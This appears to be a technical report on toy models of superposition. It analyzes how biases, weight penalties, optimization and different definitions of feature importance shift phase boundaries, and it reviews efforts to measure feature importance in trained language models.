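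Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove that superposition can reduce the loss much more with a nonlinear activation than with a linear one. Their features are equally important and take positive and negative values symmetrically. The network has no bias, and its activation raises each readout to an odd power q. They measure how far the loss can fall below that of a network that always outputs zero. Without overlapping vectors, this reduction is of order pm, and a linear network (q = 1) can achieve no more than this even if its vectors overlap. With a higher power, more than m^q features, and p below about 1/m^q, the reduction reaches order pm^q. For a cubic activation and ten dimensions, m^q is 1,000, although the theorem doesn't give the constants.

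The reason is that raising a small number to a power q shrinks it. Vectors spread evenly through m dimensions overlap by about 1/√m, so one active feature causes a squared error of about 1/m^q in each inactive one. About m^q features can then share the space before these errors add up to the size of the signal (own arithmetic). This doesn't help an antipodal pair, whose overlap is −1, because the cube of −1 is still −1. A ReLU removes negative interference of any size, while an odd power weakens small interference of either sign. The activation therefore affects both which arrangements are worth using and how rare features must be before they share dimensions.

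### Removing the bias

Without a bias, the readout of a dropped feature is zero instead of the feature's average value. The error from dropping the second of two features rises from r(p/3 − p²/4) to rp/3, where r is again its importance relative to the first. The loss of an antipodal pair with zero biases is still (1 + r)p²/6, so sharing beats dropping when

p < 2r / (1 + r)

The threshold moves from 0.57 to 1 at r = 1, from 0.44 to 0.67 at r = 0.5, and only from 0.16 to 0.18 at r = 0.1 (own arithmetic). The bias matters little for rare features because their average value is close to zero.

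This comparison leaves out the arrangement that McGrath found in his exact solution for the network without a bias. When features are frequent and both matter, the best weights are close to W = [0.71, 0.71], so both vectors point the same way and both readouts equal (x₁ + x₂)/2. The output no longer distinguishes the features, but if both are usually on, their average is a better guess for either one than zero is. The table compares the losses at r = 1 (own arithmetic).

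| Feature probability p | One feature dropped | Antipodal pair | Both the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

The same-way arrangement has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, equal to the loss from dropping a feature in a network with a bias. At equal importance, the antipodal region therefore still ends at p = 4/7, or at about 0.58 if the vectors can adjust their lengths (own arithmetic). Removing the bias changes the arrangement beyond that edge but hardly moves the edge.

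As the features become more unequal in importance, the same-way arrangement gradually approaches dropping the less important one. For r = 0.1 and features that are always on, W = [0.92, 0.24] has a loss of 0.028, compared with 0.033 for W = [1, 0]. Without a bias, a small positive second weight always lowers the loss, so W = [1, 0] is never exactly the minimum (own arithmetic). With a bias, the same-way arrangement only ties with dropping at r = 1, as it does in the linear network.

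For very rare features, the bias matters differently, by making arrangements with positive overlap worthwhile. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact loss for inputs with exactly one active feature. The losses below are for three of the possible arrangements of six equally important features in two dimensions. The figures without biases, and the one for two pairs with biases, are this report's calculations.

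| Arrangement | Without biases | With the best biases |
|---|---|---|
| Two antipodal pairs, two features dropped | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Pentagon, one feature dropped | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 0.111 | 0.048 |

The importances are the same in both columns, but the pentagon is slightly better than the other two without biases, and the hexagon is clearly best with them. The hexagon's biases have to be strongly negative (−0.62, compared with −0.28 for the pentagon).

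### Penalizing large weights

The weight penalty in *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* shrinks the antipodal region because an antipodal pair needs two large weights. The post's network has no bias, but its calculation compares only four arrangements and omits the one McGrath found. This omission may partly explain why the calculated and trained diagrams don't quite match.

The omission matters more as the penalty grows. The squared weights of W = [0.71, 0.71] add up to 1, while those of an antipodal pair add up to 2, so the penalty is smaller when both vectors point the same way. At equal importance and with these fixed lengths, a penalty of λ = 0.02 lowers the upper edge of the antipodal region from p = 0.57 to 0.50 (own arithmetic). The penalty therefore shrinks the region at both ends, where features are frequent and where they are rare.

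In larger toy networks, Liu and colleagues varied both weight decay and how unequal the feature frequencies were. The fraction of features represented followed a similar pattern at several widths. They recommend using weight decay to control the degree of superposition.

### Runs that get stuck

Even when the loss function is fixed, training may not reach its lowest point. McGrath found that some combinations of importance and sparsity give the two-feature loss two minima. Near a phase boundary, far fewer starting points can lead to the better minimum than to the worse one.

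This affects how to read the 2022 diagrams, in which each point is the average of ten trained networks with the worst one discarded. Discarding one network removes only one failure. If one run in five got stuck, at least one stuck network would remain in the average at 62% of the points. If one in twenty did, this would happen at 9% of them (own arithmetic). Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem for the small networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer by taking the best of 1,000 runs. Even if only 1% of runs reached the lowest loss, the sample would almost certainly include one. They report that typical runs often looked similar to the best one, but that choosing the best revealed more structure.

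"Toy Models of Superposition" reports that, for the pentagon, gradient descent has trouble moving between geometries and often ends in one that isn't optimal. It also reports that models with two hidden dimensions were much harder to optimize than those with three. In larger networks with equally important features, individual features jumped from one capacity to another during training, and the loss dropped suddenly each time.

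Chen and colleagues explain such jumps in their network with six features and two dimensions. They prove that several regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Near one of these points, training slows and the loss stays almost constant until the weights move away. Their networks that started close to a square of four vectors passed through several variants of the square, and some went on to the pentagon.

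Chen and colleagues saw no run go from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the best pentagon's loss is 28% higher than the hexagon's (own arithmetic). Each run lasted 4,500 passes through 1,000 inputs, or 225,000 steps (own arithmetic), so too little training is an unlikely explanation. They suggest that the move may be possible but very improbable at any one step. They chose the starting points to make the plateaus visible, so the runs don't show how often a network with random starting weights would end in a pentagon.

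They also studied the Bayesian posterior, which assigns a probability to every set of weights according to how well it fits the training data. Between 600 and 700 training examples, most of the probability moved from pentagons to hexagons. With less data, the posterior favors the pentagon because more settings of the weights produce nearly the same loss. The amount of data can therefore also move a boundary, at least when weights are chosen this way.

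Some networks can reach the same loss with different arrangements of features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix and trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recover them. The network had more neurons than features, so features did not have to share neurons. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but differed greatly in how many neurons responded to only one feature. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron. Starting the biases near −1 gave a similar result at every learning rate they tried. Shi and colleagues describe related work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in which random starting weights assign several features to one neuron and regularization or noise keeps them there.

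### Runs that stop too early

Features can appear to share dimensions only because training was too short. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit, measured this in networks with 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions. After 1,500 steps, about 8% of the features appeared to share dimensions at S = 0.95 and about 82% at S = 0.99. After 8,000 steps, none did, and the loss was close to zero.

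The audit's explanation is that the network learns slowly about rare features because they appear in few training batches. The delay is even longer for vectors that point partly in opposite directions, because the ReLU removes their interference from the output unless both features are on. At S = 0.99, a given pair is on together in only one input in 10,000 (own arithmetic). Random starting weights contain many such overlaps, and training does little to remove them until the features have occurred together often enough.

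The audit then tested 40, 80 and 160 features in the 20 dimensions, with three random seeds for each setting. The table shows the fraction of features that the audit classified as dedicated.

| Sparsity S | 2 features per dimension | 4 per dimension | 8 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

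These can't be dedicated features in the usual sense, because 20 dimensions have room for only 20 of them, a fraction of at most 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125 in the three columns. The excess comes from the error in the audit's dimensionality formula described earlier. If a network behaves like the linear one and projects its input onto a 20-dimensional subspace, the formula gives exactly 1 for every feature with a non-zero vector, however much the vectors overlap (own arithmetic).

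The table is still useful for showing where networks stop behaving like the linear one. With two features per dimension, most features have left that regime by S = 0.3. With four or eight, this happens at around S = 0.6. By these numbers, superposition requires more sparsity when there are more features per dimension, although the audit's caption states the opposite. The "third regime" the audit reports for 160 features at S = 0.99 is probably the full representation described earlier.

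The geometry can keep changing after the loss curve flattens. In runs with unequal feature frequencies, Jermyn and colleagues saw the number of single-feature neurons keep rising well after that point. Rare features contribute so little to the loss that learning them barely changes the curve.

### Which boundaries belong to the loss

A boundary comes from the loss if a calculation of the minimum predicts it, and from the optimizer if it depends on the starting weights or the length of training. Guo and colleagues predicted their critical width by minimizing an approximate loss, and their trained networks matched the prediction, so that boundary comes from the loss. McGrath solved for the minimum without training a network, so the edge of the antipodal region near p = 4/7 and his same-way phase also come from the loss. These two results hold only for a particular activation, bias and penalty,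 but those are part of the loss, not the optimizer.

The optimizer caused the sharing that the audit found with 20 features in 20 dimensions, since the sharing disappeared with more training. The optimizer also caused a network's failure to move from a pentagon to a better hexagon, although more training didn't help in that case. Ivanov and colleagues argue that regular arrangements using all of the capacity are stable under gradient descent. This would explain why such shapes persist, but a stable shape may not have the lowest loss.

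The 2022 two-feature diagram is blurred where its three regions meet. The blur could reflect a gradual change, which McGrath's solution predicts there, or it could come from averaging successful and stuck runs. Plotting the ten networks at each point separately would show whether their weights are all similar, as expected from a gradual change, or fall into two distinct groups, as expected from stuck runs.

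## What would play the role of importance in real training

A language model trains on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token (word or word piece) that came next. This loss has no term for features, so a feature can affect it only if later layers use that feature to predict tokens. Elhage and colleagues likewise explain that, in a real network, the counterpart to the first part of their two-part loss would be how much a feature could improve predictions if the network represented it accurately.

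That description doesn't determine which quantity should replace I_i. In the toy loss, I_i is the same on every input, applies equally to small and large errors, and doesn't depend on which other features the network stores. Probably no quantity in a real network has all three properties. These differences matter only if they would move the boundaries of the phase diagram.

### The scale of a feature

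The simplest candidate is how large a feature's values are. Suppose the network reads features out with a separate matrix V instead of the transpose of W:

x′ = ReLU(VWx + b)

Now multiply each feature by the square root of its importance, so that z_i = √I_i x_i. To compensate, divide column i of W by √I_i, and multiply row i of V and the bias b_i by √I_i. The hidden state doesn't change. Each output is multiplied by √I_i, because a ReLU passes positive factors through unchanged. The ordinary, unweighted squared error on the rescaled features is then

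Σ_i (z_i − z′_i)² = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

In terms of the loss, a feature with importance 4 is equivalent to a feature with importance 1 and values twice as large (own arithmetic). Gradient descent can still take a different path in the two versions, and a penalty on large weights would affect them differently.

Tied weights break the equivalence because they use the same vector to write and read each feature, whereas the rescaling divides the writing vector by √I_i and multiplies the reading vector by it. The difference is large even in the smallest network. The table gives the feature probability below which representing two features as an antipodal pair gives a lower loss than dropping the second, where r is the second feature's importance relative to the first (calculated for this report).

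| r | Tied weights, importance in the loss | Tied weights, second feature multiplied by √r | Untied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The first two columns of thresholds assume W = [1, −1]. In the last column, the network writes the second feature with strength a and reads it with strength 1/a, with the a that minimizes the loss. At r = 0.1 the best a is about 0.025. The second feature then hardly interferes with the first. The network loses the second feature on most inputs where both are on, but this adds little to the loss because that feature is less important.

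With untied weights, the assigned importance thus has almost no influence on whether the network stores the second feature. The sloping side of the two-feature diagram, where less important features have to be rarer before they can share a dimension, depends on the tied weights as well as on the importances. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar arrangement, which they call asymmetric superposition, in their absolute-value networks, whose weights were untied. In their example, the network writes two features with weights 2 and −½ and reads them with ½ and 2. Such arrangements need large output weights (about 39 in the case above), so weight decay or noise in the hidden state would limit them.

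In a real network, scale alone can't measure a feature's importance, because the feature's units are a convention. Doubling its values and halving its vector leaves the hidden state unchanged. Scale has a definite meaning only when some objective compares errors in fixed units. For example, a standard sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a model's activations with the smallest squared error. If it misses a feature with value x_i whose vector W_i is at right angles to the others, the error is x_i²|W_i|², so features that contribute more to the length of the activation count for more.

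That may be the wrong ranking for the model itself. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, argue that this training biases autoencoders against features that have small activations but strongly influence the output. They use gradients as well as activations to choose which features the autoencoder keeps on each input. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, warn that a feature's effect on reconstruction error may not reflect its importance to the network's performance. They train the autoencoder to preserve the model's output probabilities instead, so a feature's importance depends on its effect on the output rather than on its size.

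### Covariance with the target

In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, importance is proportional to the covariance between the target y and x_i², so anyone with the inputs and targets can calculate it without training a network.

For other tasks, covariance can miss important features. Suppose the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise, and each feature is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither feature covaries with the answer, but together they determine it. Covariance can also make a feature that plays no part in the answer look important, if that feature tends to occur with one that does.

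Covariance also depends on how often a feature occurs. If a feature is on with probability p and adds v to the target when it is on, its covariance with the target is vp(1 − p), or about vp for a rare feature (own arithmetic). Since the toy model has a separate parameter for frequency, a stand-in for importance should not depend on p.

### Loss saved per occurrence

It is easy to confuse a feature's importance with its frequency in language models too, because researchers usually average the loss over all tokens. Suppose one feature is active on 1 token in 100 and lowers the loss by 0.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy computed with natural logarithms) each time. Another is active on 1 token in 100,000 and lowers the loss by 5 nats each time.

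| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature probability | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Nats saved per occurrence | 0.01 | 5 |
| Nats saved per token of text | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

By this report's own arithmetic, the rare feature is 500 times as valuable as the common one per occurrence, but the common one is twice as valuable when averaged over all tokens. Which one ranks higher therefore depends on the measure.

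The toy model's I_i corresponds to the reduction in loss per occurrence of a feature. Dropping a rare feature adds about I_i p_i/3 to the toy loss, which already multiplies importance by frequency. Using the reduction per token as I_i would therefore count frequency twice. Dropping the common feature would then appear to raise the loss 2,000 times as much as dropping the rare one, when the true ratio is 2 (own arithmetic).

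Published work uses "importance" for both the saving per occurrence and the saving per token. Scherlis and colleagues write that capacity depends on how much each feature matters to the loss, which they call a mixture of importance and sparsity. That mixture is the saving per token, so their "importance" is the saving per occurrence. Liu and colleagues call the most frequent features the most important. Their toy features all count equally per occurrence, so this ranks them by the saving per token. They propose that in strong superposition the top-ranked features overlap with every other feature by only about 1/√m, while the remaining features lie within a small angle and may overlap heavily with each other.

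Even the saving per occurrence captures only part of what I_i does. The toy loss applies I_i both when the model reads a present feature too weakly and when it reads an absent feature as present, but the saving per occurrence measures only the first kind of mistake. A language model's loss could increase a lot when it fails to detect that a text is in French and very little when it weakly detects French in an English text, or the reverse.

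Changing how much false readings of absent features count, relative to errors on present ones, can move a phase boundary. An antipodal pair with zero biases never produces a false reading. A dropped feature produces one on every input where it is absent, because the network always outputs the feature's average value, p/2. If false readings added nothing to the loss, the network could instead output 1/2, the feature's average when present, and dropping the feature would add only p/12 to the loss. For two equally important features, the antipodal pair would then have the lower loss only when p is below 0.25, rather than below 0.57 (own arithmetic).

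### The curvature of the later loss

A more general way to define importance is to ask how much the final loss rises when later layers receive a slightly wrong value for a feature. Let e_i = x′_i − x_i be the error in feature i, and let ℓ be the loss on one input as a function of the feature values that later layers receive. For small errors,

ℓ(x′) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σ_i g_i e_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij e_i e_j

Here g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to feature i, and H is the Hessian, the table of its second derivatives. If we ignore the slopes, keep only the diagonal entries of H, and treat those entries as the same on every input, the increase in loss becomes Σ_i I_i e_i² with

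I_i = ½ H_ii

By my own calculation, this is exactly the toy loss. On this account, a feature's importance is H_ii, the curvature of the later loss in that feature's direction. Importance also compensates for the arbitrary choice of units, because doubling a feature's values divides H_ii by four and multiplies the squared error by four.

Engineers use the same expansion for quantization, which stores a network's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits to save memory and time. The expansion helps them estimate which rounding errors will harm the output. *PTQ4ViT* (2021) writes the expected rise in loss in terms of the error in a layer's output and drops the slopes, on the grounds that the trained network has converged. In *GuidedQuant*, Kim, El Halabi and colleagues (2025) trace the second-order approximation back to methods from 1989 and 1992 for removing weights from a network.

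Their results suggest that errors inside a language model differ greatly in how much they matter. When they compressed Llama-2-7B to about two bits per weight and weighted all output errors equally, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose from 5.12 to 23.31. When they instead weighted the errors by squared gradients of the final loss, perplexity was 8.83. This method weights the outputs of a layer, which need not correspond to features, so the result doesn't give the importance of any feature.

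#### The slopes

Convergence does not fully justify dropping the slopes, because it makes the gradient with respect to the weights small only on average over the training data. On a single input, the loss usually still has a slope with respect to a layer's output. The method of Kim and colleagues relies on these slopes and uses their squares as its weights.

One way to remove the slopes is to measure how far the output probabilities move from the original network's, instead of how well they predict the right token. That distance is zero when there is no error and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero. But using this measure changes the meaning of importance, because a feature that alters the predictions without improving them now counts as important.

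#### Interactions between features

The off-diagonal entries of H describe how errors in different features combine. Kim and colleagues found strong off-diagonal values in an approximation of the Hessian for weights in the first block of Llama-2-7B. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) explains that this matters for pruning (removing weights), because two weights with small individual scores can have a large joint effect and two with large scores can be partly redundant.

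Interactions like these could determine which features should share a dimension. Suppose one feature raises a token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a token of probability p, by x₁ and another lowers them by x₂. The prediction depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂, which an antipodal pair stores in its hidden dimension. Later layers that read this difference directly lose nothing, even when both features are on. If both features instead raise the log-odds, the pair's two readouts are both too low, and their errors combine to make the loss twice what the diagonal entries predict (own arithmetic). The importances are the same in both cases, so a list of importances cannot distinguish them.

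#### Variation between inputs

The curvature also changes from one input to the next. If a feature shifts the log-odds of a token whose probability is q, and the loss is the distance between output distributions, the curvature is proportional to q(1 − q), so an error matters most when the prediction is uncertain. The curvature is about 25 times as large at q = 0.5 as at q = 0.99 (own arithmetic).

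Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, give a general version of this curvature for any hidden state h:

G(h) = Jᵀ Σ J

J describes how the model's output scores respond to small changes in h, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the output probabilities. For a feature with vector W_i, the importance on that input would be ½ W_iᵀ G(h) W_i (own arithmetic). Both J and Σ depend on h, so hidden states that are close together in the ordinary sense can have very different effects on predictions. J may also be zero in some directions, where a change has no effect on the output to first order. A feature in such a direction has zero curvature on that input, however large its values are. Zaher and colleagues use this measure as motivation but don't calculate it for a language model.

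The method of Kim and colleagues calculates weights separately for each example. *REAL-Q* (2026) describes these weights as scores for individual tokens. It also notes that the method makes the calculation feasible by splitting a layer's outputs into a few groups that share scores, which discards the exact coupling between outputs.

#### Large errors

The expansion is accurate only for small errors, and dropping a feature often causes a large one. Suppose a feature raises the log-odds of the correct token from 0 to 5, which raises its probability from 50% to 99.3%. Removing the feature changes the output distribution by 0.65 nats. The curvature at the original prediction gives an estimate of only 0.08 nats, about an eighth of the true value (own arithmetic).

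A phase boundary compares the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from interference, which may be small. The toy loss is exactly quadratic, so a single importance I_i is the correct weight for both. In a real network, the correct weight for slight interference could be much lower than the weight for losing the feature altogether. Superposition would then be more favorable than a diagram with one importance per feature predicts.

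### Importance that depends on the input

The February 2025 post *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tested one way importance can vary between inputs, by making ten features matter only in comedies and ten only in tragedies. Its networks stored about 16 to 18 features, the same as networks with fixed importances, and features overlapped as often within each set as between the two.

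The post argues that the conditioning "doesn't matter" because an unimportant feature can still be active. Suppose a repetition detector matters only in comedies, an exclamation-mark detector matters only in tragedies, and the two share a direction. In a comedy that contains exclamation marks, the exclamation-mark detector still activates and corrupts the readout for repetition, even though its value is unimportant there.

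The post then turns conditional importance into fixed importance by changing the list of features. It replaces each feature with two copies, one that is zero outside comedies and one that is zero outside tragedies. Half of the 40 copies never matter and can be left out. The remaining 20 have fixed importances, but the comedy copies are anti-correlated with the tragedy copies because no text is both a comedy and a tragedy. Networks trained on these 20 copies stored all of them, with no overlap among the comedy copies or among the tragedy copies.

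The conversion also changes a feature's position in the phase diagram. If comedies make up half of the texts, "repetition" has probability p and an average importance of I/2, while "repetition in a comedy" has probability p/2 and importance I. Both give the same saving per token, but the feature is rarer and more important under the second description (own arithmetic).

In the post's main experiment, the context was independent of the features. A commenter suggested making the context deducible from the features, for example by treating a text as a comedy whenever the first feature is on, and predicted the same results for this architecture. A two-feature example suggests otherwise. Suppose the first feature always has importance 1, and the second has importance 1 when the first is on and 0 otherwise. The second feature's average importance is then p, and a network trained with that fixed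 importance should store the two as an antipodal pair when p is below 0.4. But the pair fails exactly when both features are on, which is when the second one matters. With the true, conditional importance, dropping the second feature gives a lower loss than storing the pair at every p (own arithmetic). Replacing importance with its average is therefore safe only when importance is independent of the features, which is probably not the case in a language model.

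### Learned causal importance

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) defines importance separately for each input. The method splits each weight matrix of a trained network into a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A subcomponent's causal importance g on an input measures how far the subcomponent can shrink without changing the network's output. It ranges from 0, where the subcomponent can be removed entirely, to 1, where it must stay at full strength.

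Testing every combination of reductions would be impossible, so a small neural network predicts g for each subcomponent. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalizes any change in the output. With this penalty alone, the predictor could set every g to 1, marking every subcomponent as important, so a second penalty pushes all the g values towards zero. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this approach partly because simpler gradient-based methods often approximate causal importance poorly.

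In a test of the method on the 2022 toy model with five features in two dimensions, five of the 20 available subcomponents came to match the five feature vectors, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

Because the method reduces many subcomponents at once, it can detect some interactions that a diagonal curvature misses. If either of two subcomponents can do the same job, the network can lose one but not both, so at least one needs a high g. But unlike I_i, causal importance measures whether a subcomponent is needed, not how much depends on it. The earlier features that lower the loss by 0.01 and 5 nats per occurrence could both have a g near 1 whenever they are active, so the average of g over all inputs is closer to a frequency than to an importance.

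The exception is a piece whose removal changes the output too little to outweigh the second penalty. The experimenters set the strength of that penalty, so their choice still affects which pieces count as important, but they no longer choose a separate importance for each feature.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The new version estimates a causal importance for every subcomponent at every position in a text. It searches for the combinations of reductions that most damage the output, instead of relying on random ones. This is a stricter test, because random reductions may rarely hit the combinations in which supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter.

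### Importance depends on what else is represented

All these candidates assign a number to a feature in an existing network, but in a real network that number depends on which other features the network stores. Suppose a dog classifier can lower its loss by 0.30 nats if it detects floppy ears, by 0.30 if it detects long snouts, and by 0.35 if it detects both. Each feature then lowers the loss by only 0.05 once the other is present. A classifier with room for just one would keep either of them, perhaps depending on its random starting weights. An observer who then measured the effect of adding the other would get 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the stored feature, and might wrongly conclude that training dropped it because it was less valuable.

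The opposite happens in the earlier example where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two features is on. Storing either feature alone doesn't reduce the loss, but storing both reduces it by 0.69 nats (own arithmetic). Under the budget argument, training gives capacity to whichever feature has the highest marginal return, so it could leave both features with zero capacity even though the network would do better with both. The toy loss excludes these cases because it sums a separate error for each feature.

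Later layers also adapt to the features they receive. If an early layer drops a feature, later layers get no information about it, so they don't develop weights that use it. The curvature of the final loss in that feature's direction can then be close to zero, even if the feature would have been useful in a network trained to use it. A dropped feature's low importance in the finished network may therefore be a result of the dropping rather than its cause.

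### A curve through the diagram

The two-feature diagram treats importance and frequency as independent axes, and the experimenter can set any combination of the two. Real features might not fill the whole plane. If their importance depends closely on their frequency, they would lie along a curve, and only the boundaries that this curve crosses would matter.

Information theory gives one possible curve for importance against frequency. If a feature's only use is to predict a particular token with certainty, and without it the model would give that token a probability equal to its average frequency p, then the feature reduces the loss by log(1/p) nats each time the token occurs. That is 4.6 nats for a token that appears once in 100 and 11.5 for one that appears once in 100,000, so importance rises by a factor of only 2.5 while frequency falls by a factor of 1,000 (own arithmetic). Most features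 are less predictive than this, so the actual curve could look quite different. For example, rare features might concern details that hardly affect any prediction.

How importance varies with frequency can determine whether rare features are represented. Suppose a network with tied weights represents a feature with probability 0.1 and importance 1, and can either add a rarer feature as its antipodal partner or drop the rarer one. If importance follows log(1/p), adding the rarer feature always gives the lower loss. If importance is proportional to frequency, dropping it gives the lower loss when it is more than about 19 times rarer than its partner (own arithmetic).

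Most existing experiments vary only importance or only frequency. Jain varied both in some runs, but with only five features. Real networks would also be harder to interpret if importance and frequency were tightly linked. If every rare feature were also unimportant, we couldn't tell whether a model had dropped those features because they were rare or because they were unimportant.

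## Attempts to measure importance in trained networks

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues asked whether anyone could estimate a real model's importance curve or sparsity curve. They suggested training models of several sizes, or with different amounts of regularization, and inferring the curves from the losses and from how sparsely the neurons fire. Four years later, there are several rough estimates of how quickly feature frequencies fall off, but they disagree, and there is no accepted estimate of an importance curve.

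The suggestion would work well for linear networks. They keep only the most important features, so each extra dimension lowers the loss in proportion to the importance of the next most important feature. With the 0.7^i schedule, each new dimension would lower the loss by 0.7 times as much as the one before, and an observer could work out the schedule from the losses alone (own arithmetic). If the features also differed in frequency, the observer could recover only the combined effect of importance and frequency.

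In superposition, very different feature frequencies can produce almost the same curve of loss against width, so the curve gives little information about the frequencies. Liu and colleagues trained toy networks on 10,240 features whose frequencies fell with rank exponentially, as a power law or linearly. When the networks represented all the features, the loss fell with width m as 1/m^a, where a was 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 respectively.

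### Tokens as features

For real language models, Liu and colleagues treat each token in the vocabulary as one feature. A token's vector is its row in the language-model head, the final matrix that turns the hidden state into a score for every token. This gives them a complete list of features whose frequencies are easy to count. They counted a million tokens for each combination of four text collections and four tokenizers, and in every case a token's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, the rarest token would appear less than twice in a million (own arithmetic), so the measured frequencies of the rarest tokens are based on very few occurrences.

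They then looked for dropped tokens in four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Even the shortest row of each head had a non-zero length, so they concluded that the models represent every token.

This is weak evidence about importance, because training a language model can produce a non-zero vector even for a useless token. In the toy model, a dropped feature has a zero vector and the bias supplies its average value. In an output head without biases, a zero row would give the token a score of 0 on every input. If that score is too high, training can lower it by turning the row away from the usual hidden states. Liu and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may favor non-zero vectors for unimportant tokens.

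Their other evidence is the relation between loss and width. They fitted the models' losses with

L = C/m^a + constant

using one constant for each combination of model family and text collection, and the same C and a throughout. The fit has 18 parameters and gives a = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on Chinchilla, another family of language models, they infer a value of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the value of 1 that they expect when a network represents all its features and the loss comes from interference.

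A different mechanism could produce the same exponent. A network that kept only its m most frequent features, without interference, would have an exponent a of 0.91 if frequencies fell as i^(−1.91) (own arithmetic). Token frequencies fall much more slowly, but nobody knows the frequencies of a model's more abstract features. The layers that process the text also contribute to the loss, and Liu and colleagues can only argue that this contribution should shrink at a similar rate.

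In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues judge that the measurements support one interpretation of the language-model head but do not identify the mechanism behind loss scaling in the whole network. They recommend testing whether interference predicts how loss changes when the width or feature statistics change.

### Counting effective features

Most features that interest researchers are not single tokens. To find them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. The weight on each direction is the value of a unit called a latent. Training commonly minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the latents' values, that keeps most latents at zero on any one input.

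Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the latents to estimate how many features a layer holds. They add up each latent's values over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. If q_i is the resulting share of latent i, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ_i q_i log q_i)

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F falls to about 2.6 (own arithmetic). The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

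The measure was tested on 100 toy networks with 20 features, five dimensions and importances of 0.7^i, with only the sparsity varied between them. An autoencoder with 40 latents was trained on each network's hidden activations. The resulting values had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy networks' own weights.

The measure can therefore detect how superposition changes with sparsity under one importance schedule. The validation doesn't show whether the measure could distinguish a steep schedule from a flat one, or how it behaves when features differ in frequency. Suppose a layer with 1,000 neurons represents 10,000 features that have equal strength when active and frequencies inversely proportional to rank. F is then about 740, so the measure would indicate no superposition even though the layer represents ten features per neuron (own arithmetic). Bereska and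 colleagues intend rare features to count for less, so F is not a count of represented features.

Bereska and colleagues found that the number of effective features in the language model Pythia-70M was highest in an early layer. The count is 5,600 in the paper's text but 10,000 in a figure caption. About 21,000 latents were active in that layer, and their shares of the total activation followed a power law. They call these shares feature importance, which makes this one of the few published importance curves for a trained language model. But a latent's share reflects how often and how strongly it is active, and does not directly measure how much the model's predictions depend on it.

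Their other experiments compare networks under matched conditions, where the absolute count matters less:

- Small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences had about 12 and 10 effective features. Squeezing them into fewer dimensions than that ruined their performance instead of producing superposition, probably because such tasks use most features on every input.
- A network learning addition modulo 53 lost many effective features at the moment it began to generalize.
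- Training on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes, raised the count in wide networks with easy tasks and lowered it in narrow networks with hard ones.

The first result fits the sparsity axis of the 2022 diagrams in networks with no assigned importances. None of the three results measures importance. Bereska and colleagues also found that the count kept growing with dictionary size when λ was 0.01, but levelled off when λ was at least 0.1. They advise using F for comparisons, not as a literal number of features.

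### Ranking features by their effect

A more direct approach is to remove a recovered feature and measure how the model's output changes. Olmo et al. and Braun et al. built such effects into the training of autoencoders in 2024, and more recent studies measure them for each feature.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tests the curvature measure of importance from the previous section. It reports 303 ablations in Pythia-410M, each setting one latent to zero in one context, and measures each effect as the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after. Predictions made from the curvature before ablation had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured effects, compared with 0.896 for the latent's activation alone.

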